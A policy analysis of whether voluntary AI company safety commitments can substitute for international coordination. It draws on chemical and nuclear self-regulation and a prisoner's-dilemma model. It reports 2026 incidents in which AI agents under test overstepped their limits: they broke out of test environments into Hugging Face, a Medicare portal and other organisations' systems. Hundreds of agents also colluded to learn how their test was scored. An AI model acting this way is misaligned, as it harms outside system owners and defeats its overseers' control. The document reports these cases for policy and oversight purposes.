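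The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, is the most recent independent comparison of AI companies and covers their conduct as well as their documents. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and information sharing, and the institute averaged their grades. The experts used public material and companies' survey answers, with evidence up to 3 June 2026. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Anthropic came first with a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) reports their scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01, on a scale where 4 is an A. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

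The institute campaigns for stricter control of AI, and several of its reviewers have warned publicly about the technology, so a different panel might have given higher marks. The grades also reflect the reviewers' own standards, which go beyond what companies promised. A more useful finding here, which anyone can check against the documents, is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. All four companies, or their parents, signed the Accord three months later.

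### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's change is the best documented because the company explained it at length. In September 2023 it promised not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. On 24 February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

Anthropic's main reason for easing its safety restrictions was competition. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argued that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. It said that if a careful company paused while less careful ones continued, they would set the pace of development and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid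 slowing development*.

Anthropic (2026) gave three further reasons in a post on the change. First, its danger thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing did not prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such trials finished. Second, Washington had turned towards competitiveness and growth, so Anthropic could not count on the federal government to make rivals take similar precautions. Third, the company might be unable to build some of the strongest safeguards alone. It cited a RAND report which found that protecting a model from the most capable foreign intelligence services was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

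The old policy may also have given Anthropic a reason to deceive itself. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company had an incentive not to declare a threshold crossed, because doing so would have triggered expensive safeguards or a pause.

Anthropic still promises to delay a model if it has a significant lead over its competitors and cannot make a strong case that the risk is contained. It also promises to delay if every competitor with a comparable model has strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with a rival that lacks strong safeguards, which is when commercial pressure to release is likely to be greatest.

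Critics object that Anthropic let people believe its earlier pledge was firm. The blogger thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges by laboratories worthless. Williams and Freund point out that the pledge always had an escape clause. The first version let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a rival was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards. The clause was in a footnote, and Anthropic did little to correct people who thought the pledge was unconditional.

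They also worry that other companies will copy the retreat without copying what Anthropic offered in exchange. Anthropic now publishes reports every three to six months on the risks of its models, including some used only internally, and a list of safety goals with progress updates. It kept its existing safeguards. On balance, they prefer an honest, weaker policy to a strong one that the company would not have followed. But Anthropic sets the goals and judges its own progress, and it requires outside review of its risk reports only in narrow circumstances. It also promises an annual outside review, but that review checks whether it followed its procedures, not whether the results were safe.

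Anthropic withdrew the pledge before having to act on it. The company said that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued, had "not yet arisen". This makes the case weaker evidence of bad faith than critics suggest, but stronger evidence of the limits of unilateral promises. Anthropic, which had the highest-rated framework, concluded that it could not keep its most important commitment unless its rivals did the same, and wrote that rules enforced by third parties on every frontier developer would probably work best.

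### The break-ins of summer 2026

Before releasing a model, companies test how well it can hack, usually in a closed environment that imitates real networks. Several of these tests went wrong in 2026, and agents reached real systems whose owners had not agreed to take part.

The largest known case involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face publicly disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded four days after the disclosure that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them.

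METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, published reports on the attack on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI. METR, which called its own investigation brief, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seemed to be learning how the test was scored. These findings matter because people outside OpenAI described a containment failure in more damaging detail than a company might have chosen to give.

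Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had entered the systems of three organisations during faulty tests going back to April. By September it had reported a fourth case, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The visa applications mentioned earlier became widely known only in October, when MeriTalk and other outlets reported them.

| Incident | When it happened | When the public learned of it | Checked by outsiders? |
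|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 30 July | No outside report in the public accounts cited here |
| Anthropic's agents file 20 incomplete visa applications | May to August | October | Clayton discussed the case publicly; no outside technical report cited |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | 16 July, from Hugging Face | Yes, METR and Redwood Research |
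| An OpenAI agent gets past network limits during training | 20 September | By 25 September | No outside report in the public accounts cited here |

OpenAI reported its September incident within days, far sooner than Anthropic reported its spring break-ins. A long delay can mean that a company hid an incident or that it failed to notice one. Anthropic's public accounts do not make clear which happened in each case. Both possibilities are worrying, since a company cannot report a break-in it has not detected.

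Strictly speaking, the break-ins did not violate the promises of 2023 and 2024. The companies had promised to test their models for hacking ability, and the break-ins happened during those tests. The tests harmed outsiders, but the companies had not promised that testing would be safe for others. The Accord fills that gap with a promise that models will not enter systems in unintended ways.

### When companies held back

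After the summer's incidents, the companies took steps that no law required. On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted cyber tests with outside partners and suspended some riskier training for several weeks, as it described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

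OpenAI went further in September. After the incident on 20 September, it announced a pause in all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools (software that lets a model act on other systems). It said this work would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards. It also shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Reuters cited in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

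Pauses of this kind are the best evidence that companies will sometimes put safety ahead of speed. A company that stops training leaves expensive computers idle or moves them to less valuable work, and gives its competitors time. The pauses also weaken Anthropic's argument, made six months earlier, that no company could sensibly stop alone, since both Anthropic and OpenAI then stopped some of their work without an agreement or a law. Companies may be able to bear short, partial pauses but not long ones.

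Still, the companies stopped after agents had caused harm, whereas the older pledges were meant to make them stop beforehand. They decided for themselves what to pause and when it was safe to continue. They also acted under pressure, because the attack on Hugging Face had drawn attention from Congress and the press. A company might be less cautious after a failure that nobody outside it had noticed.

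On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the promise most likely to help with that problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he committed the company to hosting outside evaluators in its laboratory, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators working alongside staff could see a failed control before release and confirm whether a pause covered everything a company said it did. Their value will depend on whether they can see internal models and publish bad news without the company's permission. If they can, their work would address the main complaint of Wang and colleagues, that outsiders have to take companies at their word.

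### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. In December 1984 a leak of toxic gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, and the whole industry lost public trust. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association made a programme called Responsible Care a condition of membership. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution, handling chemicals safely and talking to people living near their plants.

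The association asked companies to assess their own progress, and it did not require outside inspection during the programme's first decade. It could in theory expel a member that ignored the codes, but expulsion was not a serious threat. The Environmental Protection Agency enforced pollution law but not the codes, which were not law.

King and Lenox tested Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). Since 1987, federal law had required many factories to report their toxic chemical releases every year, whether or not their owners belonged to the association. King and Lenox used these reports up to 1996, weighted the chemicals by toxicity, and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined the programme polluted more than comparable companies to begin with. The industry as a whole was becoming cleaner, but members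 improved more slowly than non-members.

One explanation is that membership gave dirty companies a good reputation without requiring them to earn it. The study cannot prove this, because companies chose whether to join, and those with the hardest problems may have had the most to gain from joining. But the result was worse in a later study that tried to correct for such differences. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013) estimated that member companies' plants released about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than similar plants outside the programme.

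The same two economists found that the programme worked much better against accidents, estimating in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) that it cut them by more than half at members' plants. A plausible reason for the difference is that an explosion destroys the owner's plant and injures its workers, while pollution mostly harms people outside the plant. If the same holds for AI, companies will try harder to stop agents from damaging their own networks than to protect a stranger's website.

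Researchers could discover all this only because the law made every plant report the same facts. Members' descriptions of their own progress would not have been enough. AI has no equivalent reporting requirement yet. The state laws described earlier require reports of some serious incidents, but nobody publishes comparable yearly figures on how often each company's agents leave their test environments.

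### The nuclear operators' institute

The owners of American nuclear power plants created a stronger system of self-regulation. On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after equipment failed and operators misread what was happening. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards of excellence. The electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year, and every company that ran a nuclear plant joined.

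INPO sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include experienced staff from other companies, who watch operators at work, inspect equipment and interview managers. INPO then rates the plant. It does not publish the ratings but shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about its poor rating.

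Nuclear plant operators face financial and regulatory pressure as well as embarrassment. The industry's mutual insurer considers ratings from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) when it sets premiums, so poor management costs operators money. INPO is also backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a federal agency that licenses every reactor and can order it to close.

Joseph Rees describes in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) how these pressures combined at Peach Bottom, another plant in Pennsylvania. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years, but the owner did little about the problems until the Commission shut the plant in March 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a harsh letter to the owner's board, and the company's president and chairman both left within months.

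Rees's title refers to the operators' belief that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against nuclear power and close all their plants. Each therefore had a strong reason to care how the others behaved. They could also help each other easily, because most sold electricity in separate territories and did not compete for customers.

American reactors became much more reliable over the next two decades. Emergency shutdowns at a typical reactor fell from several a year to fewer than one. It is uncertain how much of this INPO achieved, because all the operators joined at once, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the Commission tightened its own rules in the same period. Neither INPO nor the Commission stopped years of damage at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost through the reactor's steel lid.

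### Which conditions the Accord meets

| Condition | Responsible Care, to 1996 | INPO | The Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared written standards | Yes | Yes | Promised, but not yet agreed |
| Regular checks by outsiders | Not required | Yes, with staff from other companies | Yes, by an auditor the company chooses |
| Rival companies see the results | Little | Yes, their chief executives do | No |
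| Private penalty for poor results | Expulsion, in theory | Higher insurance costs and pressure on the board | None |
| Regulator that can stop operations | Only for breaches of law | Yes | None in the United States |
| Comparable public data on results | Yes, by law | Some, from the regulator | None |

The Accord is stronger than early Responsible Care in that each signatory must have an outsider examine its controls. It also has committees of directors to receive the findings, and INPO's experience at Peach Bottom suggests that directors can force change once they know about a problem. In most other respects, the Accord is closer to the chemical industry's programme than to the nuclear industry's.

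One company's failure can affect all six to some extent. OpenAI's break-ins led to demands for rules that would cover all of them, much as the Three Mile Island accident threatened the whole nuclear industry. But unlike most nuclear operators, the six are direct competitors, and a company that learned of a weakness in a rival's model could use it to win customers. Antitrust law and trade secrets would also make it harder for Google's engineers to inspect Anthropic.

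The signatories could adopt some of INPO's methods without a new law. They could share a summary of every audit with each other's chief executives, or ask insurers to charge companies with weak controls more. But they could not create a regulator, and no American agency has the standing power over a frontier model that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission used at Peach Bottom.

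## Whether company commitments can replace international mechanisms

The Accord's six signatories cannot create a regulator at home, and their promises have even less force abroad. A commitment covers only the company that makes it, whereas a treaty reaches companies through the laws of every state that joins. Whether company commitments can replace a treaty depends on what they are needed to do.

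| Function | What company commitments can do | What they cannot do | Would an international body do better in practice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing risk information | Warn victims early, because the company sees the evidence first | Make a reluctant company speak | Somewhat, if national laws make companies report |
| Setting standards | Produce detailed technical rules quickly | Give affected countries a say | Probably not a UN body; a small network of national testing institutes might |
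| Verifying conduct | Let outsiders into the laboratory | Convince a rival government | Yes for large data centres, if states admit inspectors; not yet for most other conduct |
| Restraining a race | Support short pauses, or restraint that rivals match | Impose a cost on a rival that speeds up | Yes, if the United States and China both take part and can check each other |
| Covering developers who did not sign | Set an example | Bind anyone else | Partly, through each member's national law |
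| Redress for people abroad | Apologise, help with repairs and pay by choice | Give victims a right to payment | Yes, if states accept liability, which none has done for AI |

### An OpenAI agent in an Australian portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. It reports that the agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. At Services Australia, it got the server to run its commands without a password, then read parts of the portal's internal files and created a small test file.

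OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "minor" for personal privacy but still unacceptable. His main complaint was how long OpenAI took to tell him.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
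| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the cyber intelligence agency, learns of the breach; the portal goes offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The public learns of it | 97 |

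The email went to an address for security tips from the public, where nobody read it for almost 36 hours. OpenAI had better ways to reach the government. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, an aggregator's rewrite of other outlets' reports. Yet Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed when a parliamentary committee put it to him that Australia might never have known without the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Albanese wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

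The Australian government had few remedies. Albanese complained to Altman in person. Kwon apologised to the committee on 6 October, but Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). An Australian committee has no practical way to compel a witness who lives in California.

Criminal law offered little more. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that the government had set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether to refer the case to the police. Blaine Hattie, a lawyer quoted in Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026), called AI agents "a poor fit" for the offence of unauthorised access to data. An agent has no legal personality, so prosecutors would have to prove intention or knowledge by a person or the company, the same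 difficulty they would face under American hacking law. According to Head Topics, the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry that they had opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. If that is right, the government was partly responsible for the lack of an investigation, since the victim was a government agency that could have made the report. No court has decided whether OpenAI broke Australian law.

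The government's main response was to plan new law. On 10 November it accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review and announced an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties. Several of the recommendations are weaker than the headlines suggest. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review as asking the government to "consider" compulsory reporting within a fixed time, and asking departments to consider options for a new offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Head Topics reports that the government has already agreed to create this offence. A bill should reach parliament in 2027. Albanese did not answer directly when asked whether the June breach would have violated the planned law.

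### Sharing information about risks

The delay in the Medicare case had three causes, and no single mechanism would have fixed them all. OpenAI did not record the breach for up to 54 days. After recording it, the company told nobody in Australia for another 29 days. Once the email arrived, officials took nine more days to inform the prime minister's office.

A legal duty to report would have shortened the 29 days. An international convention could also have shortened the last nine. Members of the 1986 nuclear accident convention must name a contact point available at all hours, so a warning does not wait in a public mailbox. Neither would have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the breach yet.

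On that first delay, OpenAI has done the most voluntarily. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during these tests and that an alarm sounds if one misuses the internet. As a result, OpenAI told New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. OpenAI has also warned more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day searching its old records for more. No international body could have ordered that search, and none has the engineers to carry it out.

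But OpenAI decided whom to tell, and when. Kwon said that the company had been trying to devise "a standard to apply to our voluntary actions". ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both conceded in parliament that they currently choose whether to report such incidents, and that both said they would welcome a legal duty. Such a duty would be in their own interest, because a company that searches hard for its own break-ins and publishes them looks more dangerous than a rival that never looks, and requiring every developer to report would reduce that disadvantage. The Australian review also proposed legal protection for companies that report promptly.

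Governments already have ways to warn each other. On 22 June, three days after the still-undetected Medicare breach, the cyber agencies of the Five Eyes (Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) warned that AI was shortening the time between the discovery of a software flaw and its use in an attack (ASD, *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement*, 2026). Britain's technology department, DSIT, describes an agreement between the British and Australian AI institutes and a wider international network for measuring advanced AI. But governments can share only what they know. No Australian agency knew about the Medicare breach before 10 September, and OpenAI has not indicated that it had told an American one.

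The gap was therefore between the company and a government, and national law can close it. An international body would most help countries outside groups such as the Five Eyes. If an AI agent broke into a hospital network in Sierra Leone, the government there would have no Five Eyes partner to call. A global notification agreement would entitle it to be told, but the US government could meet its obligations only if American law required companies to report to it first.

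### Setting standards

Companies have the engineers who know how AI agents escape from test environments, and six companies can agree on a technical rule faster than 193 governments can. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares the pace of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. The US government may leave more of the rule-making to the industry. Daws (2026), in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, reports that Jay Clayton may let AI industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

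Some standards are purely technical, such as the format of an incident report. Companies could write a good format, and they have reason to want a single version. Suppose an AI agent breaks into the computer systems of a hospital chain with branches in several countries, and patients are hurt. The developer might have to file a report within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and five days under the EU's code of practice, with an Australian deadline still to come. A single form and deadline would save the developer's lawyers work and give every government the same facts.

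Other standards involve a judgement about how much risk is acceptable, such as whether a monitor that misses 5% of an agent's attempts to reach outside systems is good enough. Under the Accord, American companies make that judgement, although some of the systems their agents might enter belong to Australians, who had no part in it.

International standards would give other countries a role, but neither of the two new UN bodies writes standards. It would be more realistic for national testing institutes to run the same test on the same model, compare results and agree on a method, which their governments could then write into law. This would leave out most of the world at first, though other countries could copy a published test without joining the group.

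### Verifying conduct

Amodei's offer to host outside evaluators inside Anthropic, which Altman matched for OpenAI, is the most that companies have promised here. An evaluator with access to the logs of the June test could have seen that same day that the agent had entered the Medicare portal. That might satisfy an American customer, but it would do little to reassure the Chinese government, which has no reason to trust an evaluator invited by an American company. American officials would be just as sceptical of an evaluator invited by DeepSeek.

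Agreements between rivals need a way for each side to check that the other is complying. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, surveyed ways to verify compliance with three example policies. They found that many of the ideal technical tools do not yet work, but argued that physical access, such as inspections of data centres, can often take their place. They remain hopeful about strong agreements if governments have enough political will, which is a demanding condition.

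Inspections could work for large training runs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two governments agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, without a safety review. Inspectors visit a data centre and count 10,000 advanced chips. If each chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the site performs about 3.5 × 10²³ a day and would need about 290 days to reach the limit. The inspectors can return after six months and concentrate on bigger sites in the meantime. A site with 100,000 such chips could reach the limit in 29 days, so inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing. They could, for example, require secure logs and rerun a sample of the work to check that it matched them.

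A state could evade an international limit on training compute by hiding a data centre, or by dividing one training run among several sites that each appear to fall below the limit. Developers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed limit allows more capable models every year. Inspectors who learned enough to detect cheating might also learn trade secrets, which would give companies and intelligence services a reason to keep them out.

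Counting chips would not have caught the Medicare breach, because it happened while OpenAI was testing a model, and such a test needs a tiny fraction of the computing power of a large training run. A rule about how companies contain their agents is harder to verify than a rule about the size of training runs, because inspectors would have to read logs that the company itself produces.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), which draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, reports that researchers have proposed many verification methods but have been less clear about how to combine them so that one covers another's weaknesses. They have yet to examine many practical questions in detail, which makes it hard to judge what is feasible.

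Most of the limits a government might want to place on AI development today probably could not be verified under a treaty, but the doubts about verification are weaker for some agreements. States could check declared data centres much as nuclear inspectors check declared material. An agreement to report accidents would need less checking, because a state that cheated would gain little.

### Restraining a race

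A simple game with invented scores shows why promises are weakest when two developers are racing. An American company and a Chinese company each choose to develop their next model either carefully or fast. If both are careful, each scores 3. If one is fast and the other careful, the fast one scores 4 and the careful one 1. If both are fast, each scores 2, because neither gains a lead and both run more risk.

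Each company does better by being fast, whatever the other does. A fast company scores 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a fast one. Both therefore choose to be fast and score 2, although each would score 3 if both were careful. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the term to the leading laboratories.

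Now suppose that governments deduct 2 points from any developer that moves fast. In each pair of scores below, the American company's score comes first.

| American company | Chinese company | No penalty | Penalty on both | Penalty on the American company only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Careful | Fast | 1, 4 | 1, 2 | 1, 4 |
| Fast | Careful | 4, 1 | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
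| Fast | Fast | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 2 |

If the penalty applies to both companies, being careful becomes the better choice for each. A careful company scores 3 instead of 2 against a careful rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a fast one. So both companies are careful, each scores 3, and neither incurs the penalty.

If the penalty applies only to the American company, that company will still choose to be careful, but its Chinese rival has no reason to. The American company then receives a payoff of 1 and the Chinese company receives 4. Without any penalty, the American company would have received 2.

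The US government objects to one-sided limits for this reason, and given these numbers it is correct. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* makes the same point about states, which may refuse to limit themselves if they cannot trust others to do so too. But the game supports shared limits just as strongly, so an American official who accepts its result on one-sided limits has no good reason within the game to reject its result on shared ones.

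On these numbers, a company's promise to be careful changes the game only if the reputational damage from breaking it would exceed 1 point. If nobody can check the promise, the company can break it without suffering that damage. In any case, the Accord's signatories did not promise to go slowly.

Congress could impose the same penalty on competing American companies without any other country's agreement. An international agreement is needed only for competition with foreign developers, and even then each government would have to punish its own companies. An international body would mainly confirm that each government was doing so.

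### Where the game misleads

The game has a single round, but real developers release new models every few months and watch each other constantly. Suppose each company is careful until its rival cheats, and fast in every round after that. A company that cheats gains 1 point now (4 instead of 3) and loses 1 point in every later round (2 instead of 3). Cheating leaves it worse off if it expects more than one further round on average, which is true when each round has a better than even chance of leading to another. Restraint could then last without a treaty, if each company could see what the other was doing.

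Companies are less likely to keep their commitments if one of them expects the competition to end. "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter signed by employees of leading AI companies in July 2026, says those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A developer that expected the first company to do so to stay ahead permanently would see little to lose by breaking its commitments just before that point.

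The scores also leave out the harm a company suffers from its own accidents. If being fast loses a developer an average of 1.5 points through break-ins, lawsuits and lost customers, it scores 2.5 by being fast and 3 by being careful against a careful rival, and 0.5 and 1 against a fast one. The company would then slow down out of self-interest, whatever its rival did. Something like this happened in the summer. Altman told an interviewer that the attack on Hugging Face was the first breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. He added that the industry might have to slow down to "give ourselves enough time for society to harden", Axios reported.

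Only losses to the company count in this way. After the Medicare breach, OpenAI apologized, lost some trust and paid for part of an expensive review, while Australian officials had to investigate and repair their own system. The game does not include Australia, so two developers could both be satisfied with their scores while people in other countries bore much of the risk.

A large lead also changes the result. Suppose the American company is so far ahead that, against a fast rival, it scores 3 by being careful and only 2 by being fast. It would then prefer to be careful. If the United States leads by as much as Trump says, its companies may already be in this position.

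Imperfect verification can undo the best result in the table, in which both developers are careful. If inspectors catch only some of those who cheat, a developer will weigh the penalty by the chance of being caught. Being fast gains 1 point, so a penalty of 2 deters cheating only if inspectors catch more than half of it. With a penalty of 10, they would need to catch just over a tenth. Governments could make up for poor inspections with harsh penalties, but they would then have to be very sure that an accused country had cheated.

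### Developers who did not sign

Company commitments can include companies from several countries. Chinese, French and Emirati companies joined American ones in making the Seoul commitments of 2024, though many companies kept them late or not at all. The Accord is not designed to cover foreign companies. Its signatories are all American, and it gives DeepSeek in China or Mistral in France no reason to change anything.

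Open-weight models are the hardest to cover with company commitments or laws. Their developers publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it on private computers and train away its safeguards. The developer cannot recall the model afterwards, and an audit of the developer's controls doesn't show what other people will do with their copies. A commitment or law is therefore useful only if it applies before the weights are published.

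AI companies disagree about open weights. Willison, a software blogger, notes that Anthropic did not sign a public letter in July 2026 praising the tradition of building on existing technologies. Anthropic replied that it had never called for a ban on open-weight models, but it did want governments to crack down on large-scale "distillation", in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. Companies that disagree this much about whether publishing weights is a danger or a benefit are unlikely to jointly promise to restrict it.

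National law can bind some developers that have not signed voluntary commitments, as the EU's AI Act already does in Europe. Australia plans to require frontier developers operating in the country to report incidents quickly, give independent evaluators access, and maintain security controls during development and after release, according to Telecompaper's *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*. Such rules are harder to enforce against a developer that publishes its model weights online and has no office, customers or bank account in the country.

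A treaty would not reach that developer either if its home state stayed out. But training a frontier model takes so many chips that few countries can host it. If China joined and allowed its laboratories to publish a model's weights only after the model passed a safety test, the agreement would cover far more of the risk than another promise by American companies. The United States cannot achieve this through domestic regulation, and it could not expect China to accept such a test while refusing one for American companies.

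### Redress for people abroad

A company that harms someone in another country can choose to apologise, help with repairs and pay compensation. OpenAI apologised to Australia and gave officials technical information to help them investigate and fix the weakness. In a worse case, victims would want a right to payment that did not depend on the company's goodwill. They could sue in an American court, but they would face the same uncertainties about negligence and defective software as American victims, with greater expense and distance.

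The United States has accepted a stricter rule for another dangerous technology. Under the Space Liability Convention of 1972, a country that launches an object into space must pay for damage it causes on the ground in another country, even if nobody was at fault. The rule also covers launches by private companies. In 1978 a Soviet satellite scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada. Canada claimed about 6 million Canadian dollars for the clean-up, and the Soviet Union paid 3 million in 1981.

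A similar rule for AI would let Australia claim against the US government if an American company's agent destroyed records in an Australian hospital. The US government could then recover the money from the company. This liability would give American officials a financial reason to supervise testing closely, without an international authority telling them how. Victims would still have to show where the agent came from. That was easy in June only because OpenAI admitted it, and it might be impossible if a stranger had modified an open-weight model.

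None of the main UN proposals includes liability of this kind. Most would do no more for an Australian patient than the Accord does.

### Who wants coordination

Many people inside the leading AI companies do not think company promises are enough. On 28 July 2026, employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported an early count of signatures, which later passed 1,300. Signatories included Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). The blogger Zvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

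The letter's signatories want the means to slow down if it ever becomes necessary. This is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown, and a sensible one, since verification tools take years to build. An employee's signature does not commit their employer to anything.

In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Besides outside evaluators, he called for industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress and for global cooperation. Anthropic could not deliver either of those alone, because coordination requires agreement from rivals and some protection from antitrust law, and global cooperation requires governments. Amodei's plan therefore assumes that company commitments are a first step.

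On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic told the UN Security Council that no single actor should dominate AI, and urged countries to manage its risks together, according to Anews. The administration suspects that such appeals are meant to protect the companies that already lead. But the appeals are not good evidence of bad faith, because companies in a prisoner's dilemma would also ask for a penalty that applied to everyone.

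Michael Kratsios answered them at the same meeting by urging each country to legislate for itself. Australia is now doing so, and its experience is the best available test of his advice. National law can order a company to report and punish it for refusing, which neither the Accord nor a UN panel can do. But it is slow when a government starts legislating only after the harm, as the 2027 bill shows. A country of Australia's size also has limited power over companies this rich. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said it is "almost impossible to fine them enough" and wants the people who run them to face criminal liability.

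Kratsios's advice also assumes that Washington will accept the laws other countries write. Cyprus Mail notes that Washington has already criticised Australia for banning children under 16 from social media, a rule that falls mostly on American companies. If the United States opposes both a common rule and the national rules that replace it, other governments can rely only on the companies' promises.

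For anyone worried mainly about an AI race, an agreement between just the United States and China is more appealing than a global one. The two countries hold most of the world's AI computing power, and two governments can agree on terms more easily than 193. If both restrained their developers and could verify each other's compliance, they would remove most of the pressure to race, and other countries would be safer without signing anything.

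The two governments in a bilateral deal would also write the terms to suit themselves. They would have no duty to warn or compensate a third country, and the deal would cover European developers only if the EU copied it. The incident channel that the US and China agreed in September would not have helped Australia in June, even if it had been working perfectly then, because Australia is not part of it.
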